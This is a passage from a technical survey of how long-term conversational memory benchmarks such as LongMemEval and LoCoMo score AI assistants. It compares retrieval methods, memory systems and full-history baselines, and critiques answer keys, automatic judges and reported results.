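Both benchmarks borrow much of their design from reading comprehension tests, in which a model typically reads a fixed passage, answers questions about it, and is scored on how well its words match short reference answers. Wu and colleagues explain that researchers moved from judging generated replies to question answering to measure the accuracy of memory more precisely. LoCoMo stays especially close to the reading comprehension format because its conversations are short enough for a current language model to read in one go.

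LongMemEval also borrows from the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which researchers hide a short piece of information (the needle) in a long document (the haystack) and ask a model to find it. The adjustable length comes from this test. Wu and colleagues argue that their version is harder and more realistic because a system may have to combine facts from as many as six sessions, each a full conversation about something else.

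The filler is less realistic. Haystack tests usually surround the evidence with text that has little to do with it, and Wu and colleagues chose filler that was unrelated to the evidence and unlikely to contradict it. This keeps the answer key valid, since a stray remark about a 60-hour week would cast doubt on the answer "50". But people return to the same subjects. Someone who works long hours in busy seasons would probably mention it in many conversations, with slightly different figures and sometimes only as a plan, which would make the right mention harder to find. Adding more unrelated chats makes a history longer but adds little of this confusion.

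## What a right answer shows about recall, time, updating and abstention

A LongMemEval score combines results on several kinds of question, so two systems can have nearly the same score but quite different strengths. The table shows the results that Li and colleagues report for two memory systems, A-Mem and LightMem, both running on the language model GPT-4.1-mini.

| What the question is about | Questions | A-Mem | LightMem |
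|---|---|---|---|
| Something the user said in one session | 70 | 95.7% | 90.0% |
| Something the assistant said in one session | 56 | 100% | 23.2% |
| A preference of the user's | 30 | 63.3% | 76.7% |
| Facts from several sessions | 133 | 61.7% | 51.1% |
| Facts that changed | 78 | 82.1% | 88.5% |
| Time | 133 | 52.6% | 84.2% |
| All questions | 500 | 71.6% | 69.6% |

The total scores of LightMem and A-Mem differ by only two points. But A-Mem correctly answered every question about what the assistant had said, while LightMem got fewer than a quarter of them right. A-Mem did far worse than LightMem on questions about time. Thirty of the 500 questions, drawn from across these types, have no answer in the history and test whether a system abstains.

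### Finding one statement

The easiest questions, such as the one about the 45-minute commute, need only one statement from one session. In another of these questions, the user wants the name of a romantic restaurant in Rome that the assistant once recommended (Roscioli). The system has to store the recommendation, find it and copy out the name.

A right answer is fairly good evidence that all this happened, but a model can also produce one in other ways. Roscioli is a real restaurant, and a language model wrote the original recommendation, so another model with no access to the history might guess the same name. The commute time is harder to guess, although 45 minutes is not unusual.

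Wrong answers to questions about what the assistant said can be more informative than right ones, because they may reveal a decision about what to store. In 2024, ChatGPT and Coze kept nothing that the assistant had said, so Wu and colleagues left these questions out when they tested the two products. LightMem's score of 23% may well reflect a similar decision, in which case a better search wouldn't help.

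### Counting and combining

The question about how many musical instruments the user owns draws on remarks from four sessions, and none of them contains the word "instrument". In one, the user is looking for a piano technician to service a Korg B1, and in another the user is thinking of selling an old drum set. The system has to find all four remarks, and the model has to recognise that the user owns the Korg, count the drum set because the user hasn't sold it yet, and add up the total.

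The reference answer is "4", which doesn't show most of that work. A system that missed the drum set but counted a friend's ukulele would also answer four, and small whole numbers are easy to guess. A reply that lists the four instruments but never gives a total can also pass, because the judge's instructions accept a reply that contains all the intermediate steps.

A correct list is better evidence of recall than a correct number, which a system could reach by miscounting. One LoCoMo question is "Which of Joanna's screenplays were rejected by production companies?" The memory system in *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* took five rounds of searching to answer it. It found Joanna's submissions and rejections, looked up the details, and matched them by date before concluding that companies had rejected the first and third screenplays.

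Wu and colleagues found that replacing the stored conversations with facts extracted from them lowered accuracy overall, because details were lost, but raised it on questions that combine information from several sessions. They suspect that short facts in a uniform format are easier to retrieve and read together. A developer who tuned a system on the instrument question alone might therefore discard information that other questions need.

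Even if the system didn't guess, a correct answer of "four" doesn't show that it had a list of the user's instruments before the question was asked. It may have stored four unlinked remarks and connected them only because the question contained the word "instruments". If the same user asked for help choosing home insurance, a good adviser might mention the instruments, and the system would have to connect the remarks without that word.

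### Finding a date and doing the sum

On 25 June, a user asks, "How many months have passed since my last museum visit with a friend?" The history shows that the user toured the Science Museum in January with a friend who is a chemistry professor. Later the user visited the Natural History Museum with their father and heard a lecture at the History Museum. The answer is five months.

This task depends partly on memory. The system has to find the visits, pick the one with the friend, and keep the date of the session, since the user said only that the visit was "today". The visit with the father was "yesterday", so its date is the day before the session. The remaining step is subtraction, which the model could hand to a calendar program. A wrong answer could come from any of these steps, and the temporal score combines them.

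Wu and colleagues tried to improve the search by attaching dates to stored events. A language model turned each question into a range of dates, and the system searched only within that range. With GPT-4o choosing the range, the share of needed evidence among the ten best results rose from 0.55 to 0.72. With Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, the share rose only to 0.57.

The smaller model often made up a date range when the question implied none. When asked on 10 March, "Which seeds were started first, the tomatoes or the marigolds?", it restricted the search to the first ten days of March. GPT-4o correctly set no limit. A system can therefore get a better temporal score by using a model that interprets questions better, even if the stored memories are the same.

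The seed question also has only two possible answers, so a random guess would be right half the time. The museum question is harder to guess, but the judge's instructions allow a count of days, weeks or months to be off by one, so four, five and six months would all pass. That tolerance makes sense for days, where people disagree about whether to count the first one, but it is generous for a number as small as five. A system that picks the latest museum trip would fail because of the other two visits, but one that simply matches words could still pass, because only the right remark contains the word "friend".

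An assistant that answers "five months" can work out elapsed time when asked. The answer doesn't show whether the assistant would notice unprompted that five months had passed, for example because the user had wanted to see that friend twice a year.

### Is the latest mention enough?

In LongMemEval's example of an updated fact, the user mentions in one session that they took a family trip to Hawaii the month before, and in another that they took one to Paris the week before. The question is "Where did I go on my most recent family trip?", and the answer is Paris.

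A system can answer this item correctly without updating anything. It can keep both trips and take the latest mention, or it can miss Hawaii altogether and still be right, like some of the answers in Wu and colleagues' error analysis. The judge also accepts a reply that mentions the old fact, as long as it gives the new one as the answer.

In ordinary conversation that rule would often fail. The user might reminisce about Hawaii after coming back from Paris, or start planning a trip to Rome that never happens. LongMemEval has few such cases because its filler does not contradict the evidence.

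Updating is harder when nobody announces the change. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tests this case with a simulated program that must choose a tool for each of 160 successive tasks. A hidden rule determines which tool works for which kind of task, and the program's memory records what has worked so far. After a stable period the rule reverses, and the tool that used to work fails.

During the reversal, the program succeeded on 21.0% of tasks with append-only memory, which keeps every record available to the search, and on 30.9% with no memory. Append-only memory did worse because the search kept returning advice that was relevant but out of date.

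Zhou and colleagues also give a condition for when this happens. Let ξ be the probability that the search returns an outdated record, η the probability that the program then follows it, and b the improvement that the still-valid records bring over having no memory. Memory does more harm than good when

ξη > b

If the search returns the old record 80% of the time and the program follows it in 90% of those cases, the harm is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The memory is worth having only if the gain from valid records is larger than that.

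Their own system, TEPA, reached 95.0% during the reversal. It gives each record a key (the kind of task), a value (the tool), and two counts, s for outcomes that supported the record and f for outcomes that contradicted it. It then estimates how likely the record is to be valid:

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

TEPA withdraws a record if q drops below 0.3 after at least five outcomes. This rule alone would react slowly, since a record with six successes and then three failures still has q = 7/11, or about 0.64. A second rule withdraws a record when its recent success rate drops below 0.34. Withdrawn records go into an archive, where they can still be checked but ordinary search doesn't read them.

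Zhou and colleagues also tested a last-write-wins memory, which keeps only the newest value for each key and is the closest method here to "take the latest mention". It scored 21.0%, the same as append-only memory. In this simulation, the memory saved only successes, so it kept the old tool on record until the program succeeded with a new one. That rarely happens when the program keeps following the old record.

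The pattern was the same when the program ran real tools on real files, with 20.3% for append-only memory, 29.8% for no memory and 95.0% for TEPA. When a user's preferences reversed in a third simulation, append-only memory fell to 13.8%, against 83.7% with no memory. A version of TEPA that tests each new record before relying on it got 87.2%. Over the whole run, though, this version's score differed from the no-memory score by only 0.2 percentage points, so in that setting the memory did no damage but gave no overall benefit.

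Fixed rules, not a language model, chose the actions in all three of these simulations. The results therefore show what happens when a program relies on its records, but not how often a chat assistant would follow an outdated note. A language model given two dated notes side by side may well follow the newer one.

Zhou and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for a test from MemoryAgentBench. Hu, Wang and McAuley (2026) built this test from pairs of contradictory statements, putting the false one second and telling the agent to trust the later one (*Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*). On the simplest questions, append-only memory scored 58.3%, while TEPA and last-write-wins both scored 89.0%. TEPA's extra bookkeeping therefore did not improve on last-write-wins when the history stated each new fact outright.

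A system can keep old records and still handle updates well. Li and colleagues' system also has an append-only store, and it answered 97.4% of LongMemEval's update questions correctly. Its records are dated and its search can use the dates, which probably gives the model enough information to tell old records from new ones.

The latest mention of a fact is enough to answer correctly when the user says plainly that it has changed, as LongMemEval's users generally do, but not when the change shows only in the user's later behavior. For example, someone who stops being vegetarian may never tell the assistant, and simply start asking how long to roast a chicken.

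Some published results don't cover updating. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* acknowledges that its system never updates its memory store, and its LongMemEval results leave out the update questions.

### Knowing that the answer isn't there

"How many fish are there in my 30-gallon tank?" is a false-premise question. The user has mentioned a 10-gallon tank and a 20-gallon tank, but never a 30-gallon one. An assistant answers correctly by pointing this out. Wu and colleagues made 30 such questions by altering ordinary ones.

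Vectorize has published a log in which its memory system, Hindsight, fails a question with a false premise. The user had recently become a Senior Software Engineer and led a small team. The question was how many engineers the user leads as a new Software Engineer Manager, a job the user never mentioned. Hindsight retrieved 65 memories, and the top few included both the user's real job title and the team's size. It answered that the user leads five engineers as a Senior Software Engineer, and the judge marked this wrong.

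Hindsight's mistake is somewhat understandable, since many people would have taken the question as a slip. The search had found the necessary information. The failure came afterwards, when the model corrected the title without saying so and answered a different question from the one the user had asked.

Abstention is closer to calibration than to retrieval. A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. When a question asks about a 30-gallon tank the user never mentioned, there is no stored passage stating that the user doesn't own one. The system has to judge whether its search would have found a mention of the tank if there were one, and then whether it is sure enough to answer.

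A system that stores nothing could answer "You haven't told me" every time and get all 30 abstention questions right and the other 470 wrong. Poor retrieval makes refusals more likely, so a high abstention score may even be a sign of poor retrieval. A fairer test would pair each false-premise question with its true original and give credit only when the system gets both right.

The scoring of the whole benchmark also rewards guessing. Let u be the probability that a question has no answer in the history, and r the probability that the system's best guess is right if there is one. A guess earns (1 − u)r on average and an abstention earns u, so guessing pays whenever

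r > u / (1 − u)

With 30 unanswerable questions out of 500, u is 0.06, and the threshold is about 6.4%. A system that can't tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones should therefore guess even when its answer is probably wrong. A real user might prefer an assistant that admits it doesn't know well before its chance of being right falls that low.

LoCoMo originally gave abstention much more weight, with 446 adversarial questions, but many papers leave these out, and the reasons they give are not very convincing. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* argues that the questions test whether a system can detect a missing answer, which is a better reason to report the score separately than to drop it. The paper also says that most of the systems it compares don't support such questions. This reason is weaker, because a system that writes free text can write that it doesn't know. Li and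 colleagues say the questions fall outside the standard setting for comparing systems, which is a bit circular, since the setting became standard because papers left them out.

Li and colleagues' score of 89.2% leaves out the adversarial questions and corresponds to 1,374 right answers out of the remaining 1,540. Their score on the full set could be anywhere from 69.2%, if their system failed every adversarial question, to 91.6%, if it passed every one.

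### Preferences

LongMemEval comes closest to testing unprompted use of remembered details with its question about accessories for "my photography setup". A good reply has to take into account that the user's equipment is made by Sony, which the question doesn't mention. The user revealed this in passing, while asking about a camera flash, cleaning a lens and buying a better camera bag.

A right answer shows that the model can use a remembered fact to give advice, not just repeat it. But the phrase "my photography setup" in the question gives the system an exact search term. A purer test would have the user ask what to pack for a week in Iceland and check whether the assistant suggests spare batteries for their Sony camera.

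Under the judge's instructions, a reply can pass without covering everything in the reference answer, as long as it recalls and uses the user's information correctly. A generic list of tripods, bags and filters might well pass if it began with "for your Sony". Wu and colleagues found that the judge agreed with human experts on 27 out of 30 of these open-ended replies when GPT-4o had written them, compared with 30 out of 30 for several other question types.

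LongMemEval has only 30 preference questions, so each one moves the preference score by 3.3 points. Li and colleagues report that MemOS, a memory system, answered 15 of them correctly with GPT-4.1-mini and 29 with the older GPT-4o-mini. Such a large gap between two models makes it hard to treat the preference score as a property of the memory system. The preference questions also have little effect on the overall score, since a system that failed all of them could still get 94%.

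### What later tests add

MemoryAgentBench tests four abilities with 2,071 questions and histories of up to 1.44 million tokens, which the agent receives a piece at a time. Hu and colleagues class LongMemEval as a test of one of these abilities, accurate retrieval, arguing that most of its tasks mainly require retrieving the right segments. Another ability is long-range understanding, which can require the agent to summarize a whole novel.

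The third ability, test-time learning, differs most from what LongMemEval tests. In one task, the agent reads messages from bank customers, each labelled with one of 77 purposes, and then labels new messages. A right label shows that the agent can apply past examples to a case it hasn't seen. But the agent could do this by finding the most similar old message and copying its label, in which case the task would still be testing retrieval.

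MemoryAgentBench tests the fourth ability, selective forgetting, with contradictory statements. The agent can keep both statements and follow the instruction to trust the later one, so it doesn't have to forget anything. The tests for all four abilities end by requesting an answer, a label, a summary or a recommendation. MemoryAgentBench therefore broadens what the agent must learn from its history, but the agent still needs to use what it learned only when it gets a request.

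BEAM, from 2025, extends histories to as many as 10 million tokens, far too long for a million-token context window. It tests ten abilities. Five match LongMemEval's, and the others are resolving contradictions, putting events in order, summarizing, following preferences and following instructions. Following instructions is the most relevant to agency, because the assistant has to remember a rule the user set early on and apply it when answering a much later question. But the user assigns the aim and the question prompts the assistant to apply the rule, so BEAM stays within the ask-and-answer form.

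In *MemOps*, Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test individual changes to memory. They object that earlier categories such as "knowledge update" and "selective forgetting" still score only the final answer, which a system can get right without having deleted what the user wanted gone. They define five operations: remembering, forgetting, updating, drawing a conclusion from several clues, and a sequence that mixes these. For each operation, they record which message triggered it, what it concerned, and the values before and after.

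Suppose a user gives the assistant a temporary password and a separate fact to keep, and later asks it to delete the password. The assistant can fail by repeating the password or by losing the other fact, and MemOps tests for both. With the evidence placed right before the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 91.6% correctly, the highest accuracy of any system tested. But it also revealed values it should have forgotten in 23.0% of the cases checked for this, a failure that the accuracy score doesn't capture.

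Accuracy on the 2,006 questions also depended heavily on the form of the question. When Hao and colleagues scattered the evidence through about 61,000 tokens of other conversation, GPT-4o picked the right value from a set of easily confused ones 98.4% of the time, but scored only 39.0% when it had to reconstruct how a value had changed over several steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on that task, with 59.8%. Stronger models have appeared since, so the gap may have narrowed.

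Some MemOps questions ask the agent to fill in a form, draft a reminder or work out a reimbursement from the current facts. These are closer to real work than "How long is my commute?", but the user still asks for each task. MemOps diagnoses errors by having a judge compare what the system writes with the record of what should have happened, so a password that stays in the store but never appears in a reply can go unnoticed.

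Zhiyu Li, a corresponding author of MemOps, is also the first author of the paper on MemOS, one of the systems tested, and so has an interest in the results. MemOS scored 78.5% and its rival Mem0 scored 54.3%, but a plain search over whole sessions beat both with 84.5%.

LongMemEval-V2 followed in May 2026 and shares two authors with the original. Its subtitle, *Evaluating Long-Term Agent Memory Toward Experienced Colleagues*, sets a demanding standard. An experienced colleague can answer questions about how the office works, and will also tell you, without being asked, that the form on your desk went out of use last month. Questions can test whether an agent knows how the office works, but a test of whether it volunteers what it knows would have to leave it free to speak up or keep quiet.

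## Comparisons with the full history, perfect retrieval and plain search

A LoCoMo or LongMemEval score depends on what a system stored, what it retrieved, which model read the results and how strictly the judge graded the answer. Researchers measure how much each part contributes by changing it and keeping the rest the same.

### Perfect retrieval against the full history

Perfect retrieval, which papers call "oracle", is a test condition in which the model gets only the sessions that hold the answer. No real assistant can work this way, because the sessions are chosen using the answer key. The model has nothing to search for, so most of its remaining errors must come from reading. If the same model then gets the whole history, the only change is the added filler, so any drop in the score comes from having to pick the evidence out of a long text.

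Wu and colleagues made this comparison with GPT-4o in 2024. The model answered 87.0% of LongMemEval's questions correctly with perfect retrieval and 60.6% with the whole 115,000-token history. The evidence was in the context window both times, so the filler alone lowered the score by 26 points. Telling the model to write notes on each session before answering raised the scores to 92.4% and 64.0%. The notes prevented a good share of the errors made with perfect retrieval but did little to reduce the effect of the filler. For Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, notes raised the perfect-retrieval score from 74.4% to 84.8% but lowered the full-history score from 33.4% to 28.6%.

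If filler does this much harm, a search that removes most of it can beat reading the full history, even if the search misses some evidence. GPT-4o scored 72.0% on the 1.5-million-token histories with Wu and colleagues' best search, compared with 64.0% when it read the much shorter 115,000-token histories in full.

Newer models still make reading errors. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash perfect retrieval on 306 LongMemEval questions that concern several sessions, and the model failed 36 of them. In 16 of the failures, judges from two model families agreed that the model had relied on an outdated or incomplete version of a fact, even though it had been given the current version. Human annotators found this error less often than the judges did, so 16 is probably too high. Letting the model reason at length before answering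 didn't help in a trial on 50 questions.

### ChatGPT and Coze against the same text

The August 2024 study of ChatGPT and Coze made a similar comparison with finished products. The researchers typed the conversations into each assistant and also gave them directly to a model as text. If the model is the same in both cases, the difference in results mostly reflects the product's memory.

Wu and colleagues picked 97 questions at random and cut the histories to about a tenth of their usual length. GPT-4o answered 92% of the questions correctly when it read the text directly. ChatGPT running on GPT-4o answered 58% correctly, and Coze on the same model 33%. Relying on ChatGPT's memory instead of reading the text directly thus reduced the number of correct answers by more than a third.

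ChatGPT scored higher with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, at 71%, than with the larger model. With only 97 questions, chance alone could move each score by about ten points, so this is weak evidence that ChatGPT's memory worked better with the smaller model. But using the larger model didn't compensate for the faulty memory.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the products. A few short sessions fit easily in a context window, so a memory system can lose information from them but can't improve on including them in full. Its benefit comes with longer histories, such as a year of chats with an assistant, which users can't paste in whole. The study is good evidence that the two products lost facts, but it provides little evidence of how well they would work with a year of chats.

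### Why finding the right session is not enough

Researchers can also hold the answering model fixed and change the text it receives. On LoCoMo, Maharana and colleagues compared session summaries with "observations", short factual statements about the speakers that a model had extracted from the dialogue. Searching the summaries found the right session 90.7% of the time, but the answers had a token F1 of only 31.5. Searching the observations had a recall of only 49.6%, but the answers scored higher, with an F1 of 41.4.

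The recall figures for summaries and observations measure different things. High recall for summaries means that the system retrieved summaries of the right sessions, but those summaries may leave out the detail that the question asks about. An observation covers much less and is harder to match, but one that matches usually states the fact almost in the form of the answer. Observations may also have led to shorter replies, which tend to score higher on token F1.

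Even a store that keeps every word can fail if a question depends on two facts. One LongMemEval question asks how many days a remote shutter release took to arrive. The user ordered it on 5 February and received it on 10 February, in different sessions. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency*, found that ordinary search returned the order and a lot of other talk about photography, but missed the arrival. The system then replied about selling an old tripod. (This is not the team behind LycheeMemory V2.)

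Let E be the set of messages that a search returns and H the set of messages that the benchmark labels as evidence. A common measure, which the paper calls Turn Hit, counts a success if the search finds at least one of them:

E ∩ H ≠ ∅

But the answer usually depends on all of them, which requires

H ⊆ E

A search can be much more likely to find at least one of the facts a question depends on than to find all of them. Suppose a question depends on two facts and a search finds each with probability 0.7, independently of the other. It finds at least one 91% of the time (1 − 0.3² = 0.91) but both only 49% of the time (0.7² = 0.49).

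Li and colleagues tested this in October 2026 in an unusually well-controlled comparison. Every method searched the same store of original messages, the same model wrote the answers, and the same judge scored them. Their method first has a language model list the pieces of information the question requires. It picks a small set of stored messages to cover them, then searches for messages it hasn't seen yet by wording, person and session. It stops after at most six further searches or 30 further messages.

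The four rival methods are based on published systems. Mem0, for example, normally extracts facts from conversations, which it adds, updates or deletes over time and searches by similarity in meaning. The table gives the results on LongMemEval-S.

| Search method | Found at least one labelled message | Evidence judged sufficient | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 64.8% | 48.0% | 72.4% |
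| A-Mem | 82.2% | 38.0% | 68.6% |
| CoM | 80.6% | 49.0% | 68.6% |
| MRAgent, simplified | 78.8% | 56.0% | 71.4% |
| The paper's own method | 91.4% | 65.0% | 82.2% |

A-Mem found labelled evidence far more often than Mem0 but answered fewer questions correctly. Similarly, LoCoMo's summaries did worse than its observations. Most of the new method's advantage comes from continuing to search. Without that step, it answered 70.4% of questions correctly, slightly fewer than Mem0.

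The sufficiency column calls for caution because every method answered more questions correctly than it was judged to have enough evidence for. Either the language model that judged sufficiency was too strict, or the answering model guessed well.

The table also isn't a ranking of the published systems, because putting them all on one plain store removes much of what makes them different. For example, MRAgent, the system from *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved*, normally stores conversations as a graph. On 81 questions from a single LoCoMo conversation, the complete MRAgent got 95.1% right, the simplified version 72.8%, and a text-search version of Li and colleagues' method 81.5%. One conversation is a small test, but the 22-point gap between the two versions of MRAgent suggests that the organization of the store can matter a great deal.

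Search does far worse when the question gives no hint of the fact it depends on. *Keep It InMind* (2026) has 125 tasks in which an old fact matters to a seemingly unrelated question. When shown the fact, GPT-5-mini applied it 84.0% of the time. For the best retrieval setup, the 95% confidence interval for this rate was 10.6% to 23.4%. LongMemEval's questions mostly name their subject, so its retrieval scores probably overstate how well search would work in ordinary conversation.

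### What a memory system adds to the full history

For a history that fits in the context window, a memory system has to justify itself against simply reading everything. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Agentic Memory*, propose reporting the difference, which they call the context saturation gap:

Δ = score with the memory system − score with the full history

If Δ is zero or negative, the memory system has not improved accuracy, however high its score.

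The developers of Zep, a rival to MemGPT, reported that MemGPT scored almost the same on deep memory retrieval as a model given the full conversation. Zep stores facts as links in a graph, along with the period for which each fact held. When a later statement contradicts a fact, Zep marks the old link as no longer valid.

Jiang and colleagues see the same risk for LoCoMo because its conversations are short. LongMemEval-S also fits in most current context windows, but that doesn't guarantee that models will answer well.

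Two comparisons from the second half of 2026 cover LongMemEval-S fairly well. Fan and colleagues, university researchers, tested memory systems on two recent models. *MemFit* (2026) used the older GPT-4o-mini and included a plain search over the original conversations. Each paper also introduces its own memory system (StateMem and MemFit, respectively).

| Comparison and answering model | Full history | Plain search | Mem0 | A-Mem | The paper's own system |
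|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.6% | not reported | 59.4% | 51.0% | 65.6% |
| Fan and colleagues, Qwen-3.5-9B | 55.0% | not reported | 56.6% | 52.0% | 58.0% |
| *MemFit*, GPT-4o-mini | 56.8% | 61.0% | 53.6% | 62.6% | 64.6% |

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best of the three answering models, no memory system beat the full history. Mem0 scored 7.2 points below it, and 12.5 points below it on LoCoMo. With the other two models, some systems beat the full history, but only by a few points. In the GPT-4o-mini comparison, plain search achieved more than half the gain of the best memory system.

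The full history is sometimes a weak baseline. *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (2026) reports that four open models given the full history scored between 19.2% and 38.0% on LongMemEval, and that no single alternative worked best for all four. *MemPro* (2026) reports that full-history methods beat early memory systems but lose to strong recent ones. A memory system's value therefore depends a lot on how well the answering model handles long text, and developers can make their system look good by choosing a model that handles it badly.

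Similar overall scores can also hide differences on particular types of question. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, StateMem and the full history were a point apart overall, but on questions about time StateMem scored 62.4% and the full history 39.1%. StateMem keeps dated facts and marks the ones that a later statement replaced, which helps in answering these questions.

Fan and colleagues also built a test in which facts, rules and decisions keep changing. Most of its conversations are about 3,000 tokens long, and the longest is about 15,000. With the full history, DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 14.9% right, and the best model, GPT-5.4-Nano, got 27.7%. StateMem, the researchers' own memory system, got 36.3% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They designed StateMem and the test's traps around the same failures, and they say its margin is an upper bound. Still, the low full-history scores show that a test can be far from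 solved even when its conversations would fit in the context window many times over.

In Fan and colleagues' tests, LightMem scored 5.6% on LongMemEval with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, exactly the same as a model with no memory. A system that always answered "I don't know" would get about 6%. Yet LightMem gets about 64% in *MemFit* and got 69.6% in the LycheeMemory V2 paper. Most likely, something in Fan and colleagues' setup kept it from storing or finding much. This result is a reason to be wary of all such tables, since researchers rarely tune a rival's system as carefully as their own. Vendors have disputed one another's published figures for this sort of reason.

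### Plain search over the original text

Plain search leaves the conversations as they are and searches them when a question arrives. Keyword search matches words or patterns, often with grep, a standard command for finding lines of text. Vector search turns passages into lists of numbers and compares them by meaning. If plain search does as well as a memory system with the same answering model, extracting and linking facts has not improved accuracy.

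Plain search sometimes does as well as a dedicated memory system. In *SmartSearch* (2026), a method that builds no index scored 88.4% on LongMemEval-S, excluding the abstention questions, compared with 87.4% for the memory system Memora and 83.0% for another, EverMemOS. All three used GPT-4.1-mini. The comparison comes from the paper proposing the method, and the overall lead over Memora is small. Memora led by 6.8 points on questions about time, apparently because it stores dates explicitly.

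*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on 116 LongMemEval-S questions, letting them search repeatedly and decide when to stop. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both scored 93.1% with keyword search. Keyword search beat vector search in all ten combinations of model and software when the results went straight into the model's context.

The answer to the question in the paper's title is less certain than those scores suggest. The researchers work at the consulting firm PwC, and one of the programs they tested, Chronos, is their own. Chronos does much more than run grep on a chat log. It gives the model 15 vector-search results before the keyword search begins, tailors its instructions to the type of question, and includes in the searched files a list of dated events that a separate step has already extracted.

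The choice of program mattered about as much as the choice of search. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1% in Chronos but 76.7% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. GPT-5.4 fell from 93.1% to 55.2% when the software saved the search results to a file that the model had to open. More worryingly, a second experiment in the same paper reports 94.0% for Opus with keyword search in Claude Code on the full histories, compared with 76.7% in the first. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 81.9% in the second experiment and 55.2% in the first. Sen and colleagues don't explain these differences. Their results are decent evidence that current models can reach about 90% by searching lightly processed text, but they don't establish which search is best.

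The second experiment also varied the amount of filler. With keyword search in Chronos, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 89.3% on histories of five sessions and 89.7% on the full histories of 39 to 66 sessions. A model that searches doesn't have to read most of the filler, so it avoids much of the drop in accuracy that GPT-4o showed.

*Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) provides a fairer test of when to search. It compares the full history, a simple file-searching agent and eight memory systems, mostly on the same open model, Qwen3-32B. On LoCoMo, file search scored 45.0% and the full history 61.5%. The paper also tests questions about Wikipedia articles, using a collection of 9,811 passages, far more than the model could read at once. There, file search scored 87.5% and the full-text baseline 58.0%.

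Mem-T, the best dedicated memory system on LoCoMo, scored 66.5% there, five points above the full history, but only 63.5% on the large collection. HippoRAG, a graph-based memory system, scored 83.5% on the large collection but fell below the full history on LoCoMo. A LoCoMo ranking is therefore a poor guide to which method to use once the history outgrows the context window.

### Whether scores now mostly reflect the answering model

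*Memanto* (Abtahi, Rahnema and colleagues, 2026) reports a growing view that, as context windows expand, benchmark scores reflect the language model more than the memory system. Some results support this. When Wu and colleagues gave different models the same ten search results, GPT-4o answered 72.0% of questions correctly and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B answered 57.2%.

*Memanto* itself provides some of the evidence against the view. Employees of Moorcheh, which sells the search engine behind the system, wrote the paper, so these are a vendor's figures. They changed one setting or group of settings at a time and recorded the LongMemEval score after each step.

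| Change | Score afterwards | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point, up to 10 passages per question | 56.6% | |
| Up to 40 passages, with a looser similarity threshold | 77.0% | 20.4 |
| Better prompts for answering and judging | 79.2% | 2.2 |
| Up to 100 passages, with a still looser threshold | 85.0% | 5.8 |
| Gemini 3 in place of Claude Sonnet 4 | 89.8% | 4.8 |

Retrieving more text added 26.2 points in total, and changing the model added 4.8. But the order of the steps favored retrieval, because only 15% of answers were still wrong when the model was changed. The new model fixed about a third of those. If the model had been changed first, its share of the gain might have been larger or smaller.

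*AMA-Bench* (2026), which uses records of agents doing tasks instead of chats, also finds that memory design matters more than the model. Moving from a model with 8 billion parameters to one with 32 billion raised scores by an average of 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1, while changing the memory system changed them by up to 0.45. The first figure is an average and the second is a maximum, so the true contrast is smaller. These results, along with the ten-point gain in *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* with the model held fixed, are evidence against the claim that scores mostly reflect the model. But if two developers test their systems with different models, the difference between their scores can't be credited to memory.

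None of these comparisons uses the strongest models available in late 2026. Those models may handle a 115,000-token history much better than DeepSeek-V4-Flash does, which could eliminate the accuracy advantage of memory systems on LongMemEval-S.

Cost would still separate them. The full-history baseline reads the entire history again for every question, while a memory system pays once to build its store and then reads much less. Suppose building the store takes B tokens, and each question takes c₀ tokens without the store and c₁ with it. The memory system becomes cheaper once the number of questions, N, satisfies

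N > B / (c₀ − c₁)

On the *AMA-Bench* records, Chen and colleagues found that LightMem became cheaper than file search after about 2 questions and HippoRAG after about 32. The choice of benchmark therefore matters for cost as well as accuracy. LongMemEval has only one question per history, so the cost of building an expensive store is never spread over several questions. LoCoMo has about 200 per conversation, which is probably closer to daily use of an assistant.

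Plain search can use more tokens than reading the full history. In *LMEB* (2026), an agent using grep on LoCoMo used an average of 80,300 tokens to search for the evidence behind a single-fact question and 208,600 for a question that combined facts. A whole LoCoMo conversation is about 16,000 tokens, so the agent processed roughly five and thirteen times as much text as it would have by reading it once. Search compares better on longer agent tasks. *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (2026) combines short summaries with keyword search over the complete record, and no other method it tested was both cheaper and more accurate in any of five settings.

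Memory systems also differ in speed. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that saving a new memory takes about half a second in Mem0, three seconds in Zep and under ten milliseconds in their own product. They say Mem0 and Zep are slower because a language model has to process each memory first, which is plausible, although they are describing their competitors. Chen and colleagues add that token counts understate the delay in systems such as HippoRAG, which make many small model calls one after another.

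The clearest reason to replace the full-history baseline is that some histories are longer than the context window. Plain search also works for these histories, so they don't necessarily require a dedicated memory system. A more elaborate store has to keep the information and make it easier to find. Chen and colleagues checked this for 60 questions about agents' task records. HippoRAG's store contained the answer to only 10% of them. PlugMem, which also keeps the raw record, had the answer to 98%, but it scored between 16.7% and 25.0% on the three question sets from which the sample was drawn. Its search returned a short note chosen by similarity to the question, and the answering model could not retrieve the rest.

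## Audits of answer keys, automatic judges and reported scores

People who compare memory systems usually trust the benchmark's answer key and automatic judge without checking them. A few people have checked them, including developers with their own memory systems to promote. They found far more problems with LoCoMo than with LongMemEval, but they also checked LongMemEval less thoroughly.

### Wrong answers in LoCoMo's key

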